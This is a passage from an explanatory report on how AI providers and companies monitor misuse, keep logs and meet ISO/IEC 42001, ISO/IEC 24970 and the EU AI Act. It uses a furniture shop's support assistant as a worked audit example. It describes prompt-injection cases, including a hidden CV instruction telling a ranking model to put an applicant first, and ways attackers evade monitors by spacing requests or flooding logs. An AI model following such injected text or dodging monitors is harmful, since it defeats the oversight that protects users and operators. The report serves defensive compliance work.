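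The bank now has a 30-day archive that would not exist under true zero retention. A thief who breaks into its storage gets a month of conversations, and a court can order the bank to produce them. These risks move to the customer along with the log. For most banks, the arrangement is still worth the added risk because they already guard far more sensitive records.

Anthropic can again compare requests over time, and it can sell its best models to customers who had refused them. A breach of its own systems would also expose less data. However, it can no longer check directly whether its alerts are right, because its staff can't read the conversations behind them, and it can't use the text to train better classifiers. Unless customers report back, it will have trouble measuring the monitor's precision on the kind of professional security work that causes the most false alarms.

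I expect the weakest point to be a dishonest customer or a dishonest member of its security team. If a company uses Claude to attack a competitor, sending the company alerts about the attack warns the attacker. Large banks are unlikely to do this, which may be one reason to limit the arrangement to eligible organisations. An employee who handles the alerts could still dismiss the ones about himself, so the bank should have a second person check them.

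Anthropic has not published the length of the rolling window, as Help Net Security observed in September. If the window is short, an attacker benefits from spacing out requests. The company also has not explained why it chose 30 days of storage. Both details matter for judging what the system can catch.

Anthropic's documentation allows it to keep flagged conversations for up to two years, even under a zero-retention arrangement. This is hard to reconcile with its assurance that it keeps no copy after the transfer, so a customer would be wise to specify in its contract whether Anthropic may keep them.

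### Terms at OpenAI, Google and Microsoft

OpenAI's default retention period is also 30 days, with zero data retention for some business customers. In August it presented Private Safety Processing, a system it was testing for its most advanced models, as an alternative to Anthropic's rule. Axios reported that customers can either store the text themselves or leave it with OpenAI, encrypted with a key they control. OpenAI planned a wider launch and a technical paper for September.

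The main difference from Anthropic's design is that OpenAI gets the alert itself, so it can act if the customer is the culprit. But OpenAI can't read the conversation to check the alert, and an honest customer could lose access because of a false alarm. Anthropic's design leaves the decision with people who can read the text but may have a reason to ignore it.

Google's terms depended on the product. In 2025, it kept text from its Gemini developer API for 55 days to detect abuse. Customers of its cloud platform, then called Vertex AI, could ask for an exemption from abuse logging and turn off a cache that held their data for up to 24 hours. But if they connected Gemini to Google Search, Google stored the prompts and replies for 30 days, and they couldn't turn this off.

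Microsoft's 2025 terms for Azure OpenAI let the company store text for up to 30 days to monitor for abuse. Approved customers could turn off this storage and review by Microsoft's employees. A provider that simply stops storing text can no longer search it for patterns, so neither company's exemption solved the problem that Anthropic and OpenAI took up in 2026.

Google and Microsoft apply Anthropic's 30-day retention rule to Claude. Google keeps the stored text in its own environment. A Microsoft customer with zero data retention has to create a separate Azure subscription for the models the rule covers, which keeps the customer's other work under its existing terms.

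People with personal chatbot accounts have far less choice about retention. OpenAI's zero-retention controls don't apply to ChatGPT's Free, Go, Plus or Pro plans, and Anthropic doesn't offer zero retention on any of Claude's consumer plans.

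## What ISO/IEC 42001 requires and how monitoring meets it

ISO/IEC 42001 leaves it to the company to decide how long to keep the text it logs from the use of its AI system, who may read it and how quickly somebody must answer an alert. The standard requires the company to assess its risks first, write down its decisions, carry them out and check the results. Whether a weak monitor can pass an audit therefore depends largely on what the company has committed to doing.

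### Clauses, controls and guidance

The standard has ten clauses and four annexes, which do not all bind a company equally. Clauses 1 to 3 give the scope, references and definitions. Clauses 4 to 10 set the requirements for the management system. The company must decide which activities the system covers, give people responsibility for it, plan for risks, provide staff and records, operate its controls, evaluate the results and correct what went wrong. These clauses use "shall", which marks a requirement, rather than "should", which marks a recommendation, as ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment — Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of management systems* (2015) explains.

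Annex A lists 38 controls. A control is any measure that maintains or changes a risk, such as keeping event logs. A company doesn't have to use all 38. Clause 6.1.3, in the Bureau of Indian Standards edition, sets out how to choose:

1. The company assesses its risks and decides how to treat each one.
2. It works out which controls it needs.
3. It compares them with Annex A, to check that it hasn't overlooked any.
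4. It adds controls of its own where Annex A is not enough.
5. It writes a statement of applicability, which lists the necessary controls and justifies including or excluding each one.
6. It draws up a treatment plan. Management approves the plan and accepts the risks that remain.

Three lines from the furniture shop's statement might read:

| Control | Included? | Justification |
|---|---|---|
| A.6.2.8, event logs | Yes | The support assistant can reveal customers' orders |
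| A.7.6, data preparation | No | The shop rents its model and prepares no training data |
| Shop's own: no e-mail tool unless the task needs it | Yes | Annex A has no control specific to prompt injection |

Even event logs are required only if the company includes the control that covers them. A shop with a public chatbot would struggle to justify leaving that control out, but the decision starts with the shop's own risk assessment.

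Annex B gives guidance on carrying out each control. ISO/IEC labels it "normative", which normally means a text is binding, but almost all of it uses "should". Companies also don't have to explain in the statement of applicability why they followed or ignored the guidance. The University of Edinburgh's lecture slides, *Implementation of 42001*, draw the same distinction between Annexes A and B and note that the controls leave many details undefined. Annexes C and D are background material on possible objectives, sources of risk and industries.

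Web summaries can be badly wrong about the controls. Open Security Architecture's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023* titles control A.2.4 "Monitoring, measurement, and review of AI systems", but in the standard A.2.4 covers reviewing the company's AI policy at planned intervals. A company that relied on the summary might hold a yearly policy meeting and believe this covered monitoring.

The official text of ISO/IEC 42001 is the same in most places. CEN, a European standards body, approved it without modification in March 2026, and its members had until September to adopt it as a national standard.

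### What the main clauses require

Clause 3 of ISO/IEC 42001 (*Information technology*, 2023) defines monitoring as "determining the status of a system, a process or an activity". This is much broader than running a program that scores requests for misuse. For example, an employee who checks a chart of error rates every Monday is also monitoring.

The binding text covers misuse in clause 6.1.4. Before deciding on controls, the company has to assess how its AI system could affect individuals and societies, including through "foreseeable misuse". The shop should therefore write down that somebody might use its assistant to look up strangers' orders or write phishing messages. It then has to consider this assessment when it assesses its risks. If it identifies a serious risk and has no control for it, an auditor can ask why.

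Clause 8.1, on operation, requires the company to set criteria for its processes and follow them. The company must also monitor whether its controls are effective and consider corrective action if they are not. For example, a criterion might be that the shop reads every alert within one working day, and the record of each decision shows whether the shop meets it. The clause also covers outside services, so the shop has to keep some control over the model it rents.

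Clause 9.1 requires the company to determine what to monitor and measure, which methods will give valid results, when to measure, and when to analyse the results. The company must also keep evidence of the results and evaluate the whole management system. The shop could calculate its monitor's precision every month and plant test instructions in copies of its help pages. Top management must review the system, including these results, at planned intervals.

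An auditor can use the words "valid results" to challenge a useless monitor. If the shop's only evidence is that its staff read all the alerts, an auditor could reasonably object that reading alerts doesn't measure recall. Another auditor might accept the evidence, since the clause doesn't mention recall.

Clause 10.2 applies when a company fails to meet a requirement, which the standard calls a nonconformity. A customer's request for a phishing message is not a nonconformity, but an unread alert is one if the shop's procedure requires somebody to read it. An attack that the monitor misses is a nonconformity if the monitor fell short of a target the shop had set, but may not be one if the shop had set no target.

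Clause 7.5.3, one of the main clauses, also requires the company to protect the records its management system needs from improper use and loss of integrity, and to control how they are accessed, changed, stored and disposed of. A hash chain with copies of the latest hash in an outside store would be good evidence of integrity, but the clause doesn't require one. A company could rely on access permissions instead.

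### Monitoring and event logs in Annex A

Control A.6.2.6, on operation and monitoring, requires the company to define and document what the system's continuing operation needs ("shall"), but only recommends that this include, as a minimum, system and performance monitoring, repairs, updates and support ("should"). Most auditors would probably expect all four anyway.

The guidance is mostly about whether the system works well. It suggests checking for errors, measuring how often the system completes its tasks, and watching for drift, where gradual changes in incoming data worsen the system's performance. A shop could follow much of this guidance by measuring only how many customer questions its assistant answered correctly, without looking for attacks.

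Control A.6.2.8 requires the company to decide when to keep event logs, and it must keep them at least whenever the system is in use. The guidance recommends automatic logging and gives examples of what to record: the date and time of each use, the data the system worked on, and outputs outside its intended range. It doesn't mention tool calls, the user's identity or a monitor's verdict. A log with only times and out-of-range outputs could arguably satisfy the control, but the shop's six records for session s-4471 include much more than the guidance's examples.

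Another control, A.6.2.7 on technical documentation, covers how staff should search the logs. Its guidance suggests documenting which events to monitor, how to prioritise and review event logs, and how to investigate failures. This is the closest the standard comes to describing triage. The guidance also suggests having a plan for failures, such as returning to an earlier version or turning off a feature. It would be sensible for the shop to plan how to turn off the order-lookup tool while keeping the rest of the assistant running.

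### The threats in the guidance

The guidance to A.6.2.6 also recommends that a company identify the information-security threats specific to its AI systems, and names three:

- **data poisoning**, in which an attacker corrupts the data that a model learns from;
- **model stealing**, in which an attacker copies a model, for example by distillation;
- **model inversion**, in which an attacker uses a model's outputs to reconstruct information about its training data.

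All three threaten the model, so they chiefly concern whoever trains it. The furniture shop rents its model and has more reason to worry about prompt injection, jailbreaks and stolen keys, none of which is on the list. The list is explicitly open, so the shop should still consider them, but it has to know about them already or find them in its own risk assessment. The recommendation also covers only identifying threats, not detecting an attack in progress.

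NIST has compared the standard's final draft with its own framework for managing AI risks. It matches the framework's item on monitoring how an AI system functions and behaves in production with clause 9.1 and the guidance on monitoring and event logs. It matches the item on evaluating security and resilience with seven other passages, including those on design, roles and data management, but not with the guidance on monitoring or event logs. This fits the guidance, which describes logs mainly as a way to check that a system works properly. Companies can also use these logs to look for attacks, and it makes sense to do so.

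Companies may handle much of their security monitoring under ISO/IEC 27001, the standard for information security management, which the guidance on incidents refers readers to. A company that follows both standards could handle stolen keys under ISO/IEC 27001 and the assistant's behaviour under ISO/IEC 42001. It would then need to make sure that somebody is responsible for incidents that involve both, such as an injected instruction that makes the assistant reveal a key.

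### Incidents, intended use and suppliers

Control A.8.4 requires a plan for telling users about incidents. Under the guidance, companies should find out what laws and contracts require, including which incidents to report, to whom and how soon, but the guidance sets no deadline of its own. Control A.8.3 requires a way for people outside the company to report harm, and their reports could reveal attacks that the monitor missed. Control A.8.5 requires the company to work out what information it must give others, and the guidance notes that authorities may require logs.

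The controls in A.9 concern responsible use. A.9.4 has the strongest wording, because the company "shall ensure" that the AI system is used as intended. The guidance recommends event logs as evidence. For example, the log can show when an employee of the shop uses the support assistant to look up a neighbour's orders.

A.9.4 may not cover misuse by the shop's customers, because the stated objective of A.9 is that "the organization uses AI systems responsibly", which suggests the company's own use. The assessment of foreseeable misuse in clause 6.1.4 is a firmer basis for monitoring people outside the company. The guidance to A.6.2.6 also recommends considering whether unexpected uses are appropriate, and it doesn't distinguish between employees and customers.

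The controls in A.10 divide the work between companies. Under A.10.2, the shop has to make sure that it and its provider each have defined responsibilities. The shop might watch retrieved documents and tool calls, while the provider compares activity across accounts and looks for stolen keys. They also need to agree on who receives alerts, since some providers now send alerts to the customer without investigating them.

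A.10.3 requires the shop to check that its suppliers' services fit its own approach to AI. If a supplier's system doesn't perform as intended, the guidance recommends that the shop require the supplier to correct it. A small shop has little power over a large AI company, but it can ask for documentation and choose another provider if the answer is poor. A.10.4 requires a provider to consider its customers' needs, and the guidance suggests telling customers about risks so they can address them.

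### Matching the requirements to records

The table shows how the shop could meet each requirement, and which gaps would remain even if it did:

| Requirement | Record or procedure that meets it | What remains uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| 6.1.4: assess foreseeable misuse | Written assessment, with examples such as lookups of strangers' orders | Misuse that nobody foresaw |
| 7.5.3: protect records | Access rules; hash chain with outside copies | Events that never reached the log |
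| 8.1: follow procedures and check that controls work | Alert procedure; a decision for every alert | How well the controls have to work |
| 9.1: decide what to measure, how and when | Monthly precision; share of planted instructions caught | Minimum recall; attacks unlike the planted ones |
| 10.2: correct failures and their causes | File with the cause, the action and a later check | Attacks that breach none of the shop's requirements |
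| A.6.2.6: operation and monitoring | Operating plan; list of threats, including prompt injection | Scoring of individual requests |
| A.6.2.8: event logs during use | Messages, retrieved documents, model calls and tool calls | Required fields; a fixed retention period |
| A.8.4: plan for telling users about incidents | Contact details, draft notices, legal deadlines | A deadline where no law or contract sets one |
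| A.9.4: use as intended | Rules for staff; logs showing how they use the assistant | Staff use of private chatbot accounts; perhaps customers' misuse |
| A.10.2 and A.10.3: responsibilities and suppliers | Agreed division of monitoring; yearly supplier review | Attacks that the provider's monitors miss |

Most entries in the middle column are useful to the shop even without a certificate. For example, the shop can use the alert decisions to calculate precision and the threat list to decide which test instructions to plant.

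### An audit of the support assistant

Suppose the furniture shop applies for a certificate, and an auditor visits on 30 November 2026. The shop doesn't want to show her its customers' conversations. Under ISO/IEC's *Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of artificial intelligence management systems* (2025), the certification body has to ask about such restrictions in advance and decide whether it can still audit the system properly. If it can't, the audit has to wait. The shop and the certification body agree that the auditor may read all the metadata and an employee will show her the text of a few conversations with the names removed.

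The auditor first asks which activities the management system covers. The shop shows her a scope statement that includes the support assistant and its monitor. When she asks why it chose its controls, the shop gives her the risk assessment and the statement of applicability. The threat list includes prompt injection, so she asks what the shop does about it. An employee shows her the rule that blocks the e-mail tool, along with the results of October's test, in which the monitor caught 17 of 20 planted instructions.

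Next, she tests the log. She picks session s-4471 from the previous week and asks what happened. The shop finds the six records, and she follows the customer's question through the order lookup to the reply. She compares the model version in the log with the shop's record of changes, and they match.

Finally, the auditor asks what happens to alerts. The procedure gives a trained employee one working day to read each alert and record a decision. She randomly selects 40 of the 600 alerts the monitor raised from August to October. Thirty-one have a decision within one working day and nine have none. All nine date from 3 to 21 August, when the only trained employee was on holiday.

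#### The finding

The auditor records a nonconformity with clause 8.1 because the shop didn't follow its own procedure, and then has to grade it as major or minor. Under the ISO/IEC rules for certifiers, a nonconformity is major if it affects the management system's ability to achieve its intended results, and minor otherwise. Schellman, an audit firm, treats a lapse in an existing procedure as minor, and a missing procedure as major if the company also hasn't addressed the requirement.

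The auditor calls the finding minor because the shop has a procedure and followed it for every sampled alert before and after the holiday. A stricter auditor could argue that three weeks without reviews raise serious doubt about whether the shop controls the process, which would make the finding major.

#### The correction

Once the shop has read the nine alerts, clause 10.2 requires it to deal with the consequences, find the cause, look for similar problems, and later check that its solution worked.

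**Consequences.** The shop finds 138 unread alerts from those three weeks. It deletes conversation text after 30 days, so only the metadata remain, but they include whether each order belongs to the customer who asked about it. In one session, somebody looked up 61 orders in an hour, and 60 of them belonged to other people. The shop repairs the lookup tool, suspends the account and follows its incident plan to notify the owners of those 60 orders.

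**Cause.** Only one employee knew how to review alerts, and they arrived in her personal mailbox.

**Similar problems.** Customers' reports of harm went to the same mailbox, so nobody had read those in August either.

**Action.** The shop trains a second employee and moves the alerts and reports to a shared queue. If nobody opens an alert within a working day, the system sends it to a manager. The shop also changes its retention rule to keep the text of a flagged conversation until somebody closes the alert.

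**Later check.** In January, the shop samples another 40 alerts, including some from the Christmas holidays, and finds a timely decision for each.

The audit helped somewhat, although the auditor was checking a procedure and never saw the leak. The shop found the leak only because it had to deal with the consequences of the audit finding.

### What a certificate shows

Certification gives independent evidence that a company's management system meets the standard, that the company can consistently achieve its stated policy and objectives, and that it has put the system into practice. This is useful because the furniture shop's customers can't inspect its alert records, and many companies would probably neglect such work if nobody checked it.

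But an auditor sees only a sample, so an audit can't guarantee complete conformity, as the ISO/IEC rules acknowledge. If only six of the shop's 600 alerts had lacked a decision, a random sample of 40 would have missed all six about 66% of the time. If 60 had lacked one, it would have missed them all only about 1% of the time. Audits are thus much more likely to find widespread failures than rare ones. For security, a rare failure can matter more, because one unread alert may concern the year's only serious attack.

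The company also pays its certifier, and the rules recognise this as a threat to impartiality. A certifier can't advise its clients on managing AI or carry out their internal audits, and it must base its decisions on objective evidence. These rules prevent a certifier from assessing its own work, but it still has a commercial reason to keep a client happy.

Auditors of AI management systems need at least four years' work experience in information technology or data protection, one year of experience related to AI, and 24 hours of relevant training. The team as a whole has to know every control in Annex A. During a transition period that can last until 2027, team leaders can use experience from three information-security audits in place of three AI audits. These requirements are reasonable for judging an organisation's procedures, but they don't guarantee that anyone on the team could evade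 the shop's monitor or recognise a bad test of its recall.

A certificate applies to an organisation's management system. Under the ISO/IEC rules for AI audits, it must state that it doesn't authorise the labelling of products, processes or services. The shop may therefore advertise that its AI management system is certified, but it can't put the certificate's mark on its assistant as proof that the assistant is safe. The certificate must also identify the version of the statement of applicability it is based on.

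A careful buyer should ask for that statement first, and check whether the company included event logs and monitoring and whether the product is within the system's scope. The company decides how much to disclose, since the standard requires it to make its controls available to interested parties only "as appropriate". A refusal to share the statement would be a reason to ask more questions.

The buyer should also check which company holds the certificate. *Clayton Utz secures ISO 42001 AI management certification in Australian first* (So, 2026) describes a law firm that obtained one in June 2026. The certificate covers how the firm manages AI, so it is not evidence about the monitors run by its model providers. A provider's certificate would not show that the firm reads its own alerts, either.

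### A standard without numbers

ISO/IEC 42001 sets no detection rate for attacks or misuse, no time limit for answering an alert and no fixed retention period for logs, either in Clauses 4 to 10 or in the controls and their guidance. Companies should keep event logs for as long as the system's intended use requires, within their own retention policies and the law. They must conduct audits and reviews at "planned intervals", which they choose themselves.

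The closest the guidance comes to a detection rate is an example of a company that chooses a target for its F1 score. This score combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The guidance applies F1 to AI systems in general, but a company could use it for its monitor. A monitor with 64% precision and 80% recall at a threshold of 0.5 has an F1 of 0.711. If raising the threshold to 0.9 changes precision to 87% and recall to 60%, F1 is 0.710. Both settings would meet an F1 target of 0.7, but the monitor misses twice as many harmful requests at the higher threshold. A company worried about missed attacks would do better to set a separate target for recall.

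#### The case for flexibility

ISO/IEC 42001 has to suit a furniture shop, a law firm and a company that serves models to a billion people. Requiring someone to answer every alert within an hour might be too slow for an agent that can delete files and unnecessarily strict for a program that recommends furniture. According to the University of Edinburgh's slides, standards become more prescriptive as their subject becomes more specialised. ISO/IEC 24970, a separate standard on logging, is an example.

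A minimum recall would also mean little without a common test. One company could reach 95% on crude attacks it wrote itself, while another with a better monitor reached 60% on disguised ones. Some agreed body would have to build the test, keep it secret so that companies couldn't train their monitors to pass it, and replace it as attackers changed their methods.

A fixed retention period would also cause problems. A long minimum could conflict with privacy law or a promise of zero data retention, and a short maximum would help attackers who spread their requests over time. Each company can, in principle, weigh these risks for its own data.

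A standard that doesn't prescribe specific detectors also stays useful for longer. The 2023 text lists three threats and omits prompt injection, and a fixed list of required detectors would probably have omitted it too. A company that keeps its risk assessment up to date can add it without waiting for a new edition.

#### The case against it

The main objection is that two companies can hold the same certificate while one catches 90% of attacks and the other 20%. Buyers can't use the certificate to tell them apart, so the company with the better monitor gets little reward for the extra expense.

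The standard's flexibility can favour a company that promises less. The furniture shop got a finding because it had promised to read every alert within one working day. A competitor whose procedure was to read alerts "when staff are available" could have left the same 138 alerts unread for three weeks without breaking its own rule. A good auditor might object that such a procedure doesn't control the risk, but would have to argue from the standard's general wording against a client who is paying for the audit.

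Small companies may also want more help than the standard gives. The shop, for example, has no expert who can judge whether catching 17 of 20 planted instructions is good. If it sets a target of 80% because its monitor already catches 85%, it will meet the requirement for measurable objectives without learning whether its customers are safe.

ISO/IEC 42001 could have required each company to tell its customers how it tests its monitor, what share of the test attacks the monitor catches, how quickly staff answer alerts and how long it keeps its logs. Companies would still choose the values, but buyers could see when a promise was vague. The lack of a test that would make recall comparable across companies is a strong argument against setting one recall figure for all of them, but a much weaker argument against requiring disclosure. As the standard stands, a buyer who wants these figures has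 to ask for them and write them into the contract.

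## More specific logging rules: ISO/IEC 24970 and the EU AI Act

Under ISO/IEC 42001, a company decides what its event log contains, but two newer sets of rules are more specific. ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on logging for AI systems, lists the kinds of event that can trigger a log entry. The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, requires logs for systems it classes as high-risk and sets a minimum period for keeping them. In early December 2026, the standard was still a final draft and the Act's logging duties did not yet apply.

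### What ISO/IEC 24970 covers

National standards bodies voted on a draft of the standard, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), between November 2025 and February 2026. Adam Leon Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026) reported in June that the standard had reached its final draft. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* still listed it as a final draft in early December, and a catalogue entry gives June 2027 as the publication date for the European edition. Details of the 2025 draft may therefore change.

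The draft covers AI systems of any kind, including ones that read camera images, so its terms are general. A log entry can have five parts. The order lookup in the furniture shop's session s-4471 would fill them like this:

| Part of the entry | Order lookup |
|---|---|
| Time | 14:02:10 |
| Source | Order-lookup tool |
| Type of event | Tool call |
| Content | Order 7731; delivered 21 November |
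| Severity | Low |

An annex to the standard contains an information model, which describes the data in a log and how they are related. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a German engineering association's summary of the logging rules, describes the model as a sample data structure that companies can adapt. The model isn't binding, so two companies could follow the standard but use different field names.

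### The events that trigger an entry

The draft sorts triggers into three groups:

- operation, which includes software errors, unusual inputs, potential attacks, and users' requests and their outcomes;
- automated monitoring, which includes adversarial attacks (inputs designed to make a model fail), unwanted bias, inputs outside the system's domain, and drift;
- human oversight, such as an employee overriding the system.

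ISO/IEC 42001's guidance on event logs has no list like the one in the ISO/IEC 24970 draft, but the draft doesn't require a company to log everything on its list. It calls risk "the primary driver", and a company must consider risk when deciding which events to detect, which of them are relevant and which to log. ISO/IEC 24970 therefore relies on a separate risk management system. If the furniture shop's risk assessment includes lookups of strangers' orders, the shop has a reason to log whether each order belongs to the customer. If nobody thought of that risk, the shop could leave this out of its logs and still follow the standard.

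An auditor can at least challenge the omission, because the system's technical documentation must explain and justify the criteria for choosing events. The documentation must also specify how the system handles failures, such as running out of memory for the log. An intruder could cause this failure by flooding the log with harmless entries until it stops recording. Another clause covers monitoring the logging component for anomalies, which could show that somebody has turned it off.

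### What the AI Act requires of high-risk systems

Suppose a software company sells a program that ranks job applicants, and the furniture shop uses it to hire a driver. The program runs on a language model that the software company rents from an AI company. The Act classifies recruitment software as high-risk. The software company is the provider of the high-risk system because it sells the system under its own name. The AI company is also a provider, but of a general-purpose model, so it has different duties. The shop is the deployer.

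| Article | Duty | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Build the system so that it can log events automatically throughout its lifetime | Software company |
| 19 | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months | Software company |
| 26 | Monitor the system's operation, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months | Furniture shop |
| 72 | Collect and review information about the system in use | Software company |
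| 73 | Report serious incidents to the authorities | Software company |

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the amended text of Article 12, which mostly sets purposes for the logs. They must help identify situations in which the system may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights, or somebody has substantially modified it. They must also support monitoring by the software company after the sale and by the shop. The article lists specific fields only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in camera footage.

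Six months is long enough to catch some patient attackers. A six-month log would hold all fifteen questions from the user who asks one every three days, while a 30-day log would not. However, the Act doesn't say the logs must include the text of requests. Other laws, particularly on data protection, can also override the six-month minimum. Authorities can demand access to the logs that the software company controls.

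Monitoring under Article 72 is more like checking a product for defects than searching for attackers. The Act defines it as collecting and reviewing experience from a system's use to see whether the system needs corrective or preventive action. A run of manipulated applications could justify changing the ranking program, but the company doesn't have to identify who sent them.

#### Serious incidents

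A serious incident is an incident or malfunction that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of these results:

- death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

If the furniture shop identifies a serious incident, it must immediately tell the software company, and then any importer or distributor and the authorities. Under Article 73, as the EU adopted it in 2024, the software company must normally report the incident within 15 days of learning of it. The limit is 10 days for a death, and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

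An attack that a monitor blocks causes none of these results, so the authorities won't learn about it through this duty. They may hear about a new method of attack only after it has hurt somebody.

### When the duties begin

The EU postponed the high-risk rules in July 2026. One reason was that the technical standards companies needed were late, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, such as robot-assisted surgery. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the amendment, gives the delays as 16 and 12 months.

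These dates apply to Articles 12, 19 and 26. Articles 72 and 73 are in a different chapter, which still appears to apply from the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026. But both concern high-risk systems, so they probably have little practical effect until the high-risk rules begin.

### Chatbots, coding agents and general-purpose models

The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives examples of high-risk uses, including exam scoring, credit scoring, safety components in critical infrastructure and remote biometric identification. A shop's support assistant and an ordinary coding agent are not on the list. They fall outside the high-risk duties to keep logs for six months and report serious incidents. The main duty for an ordinary chatbot is to tell people they are dealing with a machine.

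The classification depends mainly on a system's intended purpose. Claude Code, which the 2025 espionage group used, is a general coding assistant, so it would normally fall outside these duties too, even though an attacker can do far more damage with it than with many recruitment tools.

A company can bring an ordinary chatbot within the rules by changing its purpose. If the furniture shop started using its support assistant to rank job applicants, Article 25 would make the shop the provider of a high-risk system, and the shop itself would have to meet Article 12. The Act exempts some systems that pose no significant risk, such as those that perform a narrow procedural task, but that exemption doesn't cover systems that profile people.

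The developers of general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, have had separate duties since August 2025. They must document the model, inform companies that build on it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. For models that the Act considers a systemic risk, developers must also:

- evaluate the model, including by testing it with attacks;
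- assess and reduce the systemic risks;
- report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office;
- protect the model with adequate cybersecurity.

Developers would struggle to report incidents without some monitoring, but these duties don't include a list of events to log or a six-month minimum for keeping logs. The Commission instead recommends a Code of Practice as a way to comply. As of October 2026, it had not asked for standards on general-purpose models, according to the European Parliament's timeline.

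### How prEN 18229-1 connects the Act to ISO/IEC 24970

Article 12 of the EU AI Act sets out what logs are for, but not how to design them. ISO/IEC 24970 has more technical detail but isn't organised around the Act's requirements. The draft European standard prEN 18229-1 connects the two. The edition from DIN, the German standards body, is *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), dated 5 June.

According to VDE's summary, an earlier draft covers using risk management to choose which events to log, logging for monitoring after sale, events for deployers to watch, instructions for use, and special rules for remote biometric identification. The draft refers to ISO/IEC 24970 for help with design. It also distinguishes changes inside a system, such as falling performance, from changes outside it, such as a different set of users. A company could use logs of outside changes to look for stolen accounts,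 but it might log only the changes that affect accuracy.

An annex to such a European standard matches its clauses to the Act's requirements. Once the EU's Official Journal cites the finished standard, authorities presume that companies following it meet the requirements it covers (a "presumption of conformity"). Following ISO/IEC 24970 alone would not give companies this presumption unless the Journal cited that standard too.

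### Which events would reveal an attack

The events in the 2025 draft of ISO/IEC 24970 differ greatly in how much they would help a security team:

| Event | What it could reveal about attacks or misuse |
|---|---|
| User's request and its outcome | A customer asking for phishing messages, if the log includes the text |
| Potential or adversarial attack | An attack that somebody or something has already recognised |
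| Unusual or out-of-domain input | A phishing request to a recruitment tool, but probably not to a general chatbot |
| Software error | Repeated failed attempts to use a tool |
| Human intervention | An employee who keeps overriding the ranking to favour a friend |
| Drift | Occasionally an attacker's corrupted data, but usually falling accuracy |
| Unwanted bias | Very little, since it mainly concerns fairness |

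Records of users' requests are the most useful against misuse by a customer, because they are kept even if nobody recognises the misuse at the time. An entry for an attack is created only if the monitor detects the attack.

Much of the information VDE lists for each log entry concerns faults, including error codes, retries and recovery steps. The attack through the oak-table care guide caused no errors, so a log built mainly around errors would contain almost no trace of it. VDE also lists user identifiers, where privacy permits, which would help connect requests from the same customer.

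Even the Act's most detailed list of log fields has gaps. Suppose a police officer photographs a stranger in a café and runs her picture through a face-recognition system to learn her name. Under Article 12, the log must include when the search started and ended, which database was searched, the picture if it led to a match, and who verified the result. The log doesn't have to include the picture if there was no match, and may not have to include the officer's name if nobody verified the result. The Act separately requires police to document certain face searches in the relevant file, but an officer abusing the system is unlikely to do so.

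#### A firmer basis for detecting attacks

Article 15 is more useful than Article 12 for security. It requires high-risk systems to withstand attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, companies must include measures to detect and respond to corrupted training data, inputs designed to make the model err, and attacks on confidential information. If an applicant for the driving job hides white text in her CV telling the model to rank her first, that text is probably an input designed to make the model err.

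This wording fits a customer's misuse less well. An employee of the shop who asks the recruitment program to write phishing messages has a valid account and may not be exploiting any weakness. Article 9 partly fills the gap by requiring the software company to evaluate risks from "reasonably foreseeable misuse", but only risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. A thief who uses the shop's account to write school essays costs the shop money without creating any obvious risk of this kind.

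*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors are insufficient for high-risk work shared between people and AI, because many serious failures come from unclear roles or poor oversight, which can leave little evidence in those logs. For example, the shop's log might show that a manager approved the ranking, but not that she never read the applications and so missed the manipulated CV. The argument is about accountability in general, but it also applies to security because careless review helps attackers.

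### Whether ISO/IEC 42001 is enough

A company can meet ISO/IEC 42001 and still break the AI Act, mainly because the standard lets the company decide matters that the Act fixes for high-risk systems. If the software company's retention policy deletes logs after 30 days, the policy may satisfy ISO/IEC 42001 but would normally breach Article 19. The standard also lets the company leave out the event-log control if it can justify doing so, an option that Article 12 does not provide.

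An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers how an organisation manages AI, whereas the Act requires each high-risk system to go through its own conformity assessment and carry the CE mark, which indicates that it meets EU requirements.

Adopting ISO/IEC 42001 as a European standard doesn't in itself create a presumption of conformity with the Act. The standards bodies wrote a different standard, EN 18286, for the quality management system that Article 17 requires. Lagonsin (2026) reported in *BSI sets AI quality standard for EU high-risk systems* that the British standards body published its edition in July. The European Parliament's timeline lists a quality-management standard, published in October, as the only harmonised standard available so far. That standard covers the company's management procedures, so the software company will still need to show that the ranking program itself meets Article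 12.

Companies that already follow ISO/IEC 42001 should have a risk assessment, defined responsibilities and an incident plan, which cover part of what the AI Act requires. The software company would still have to add the Act's retention period and reporting deadlines, and the evidence for each high-risk system it sells.
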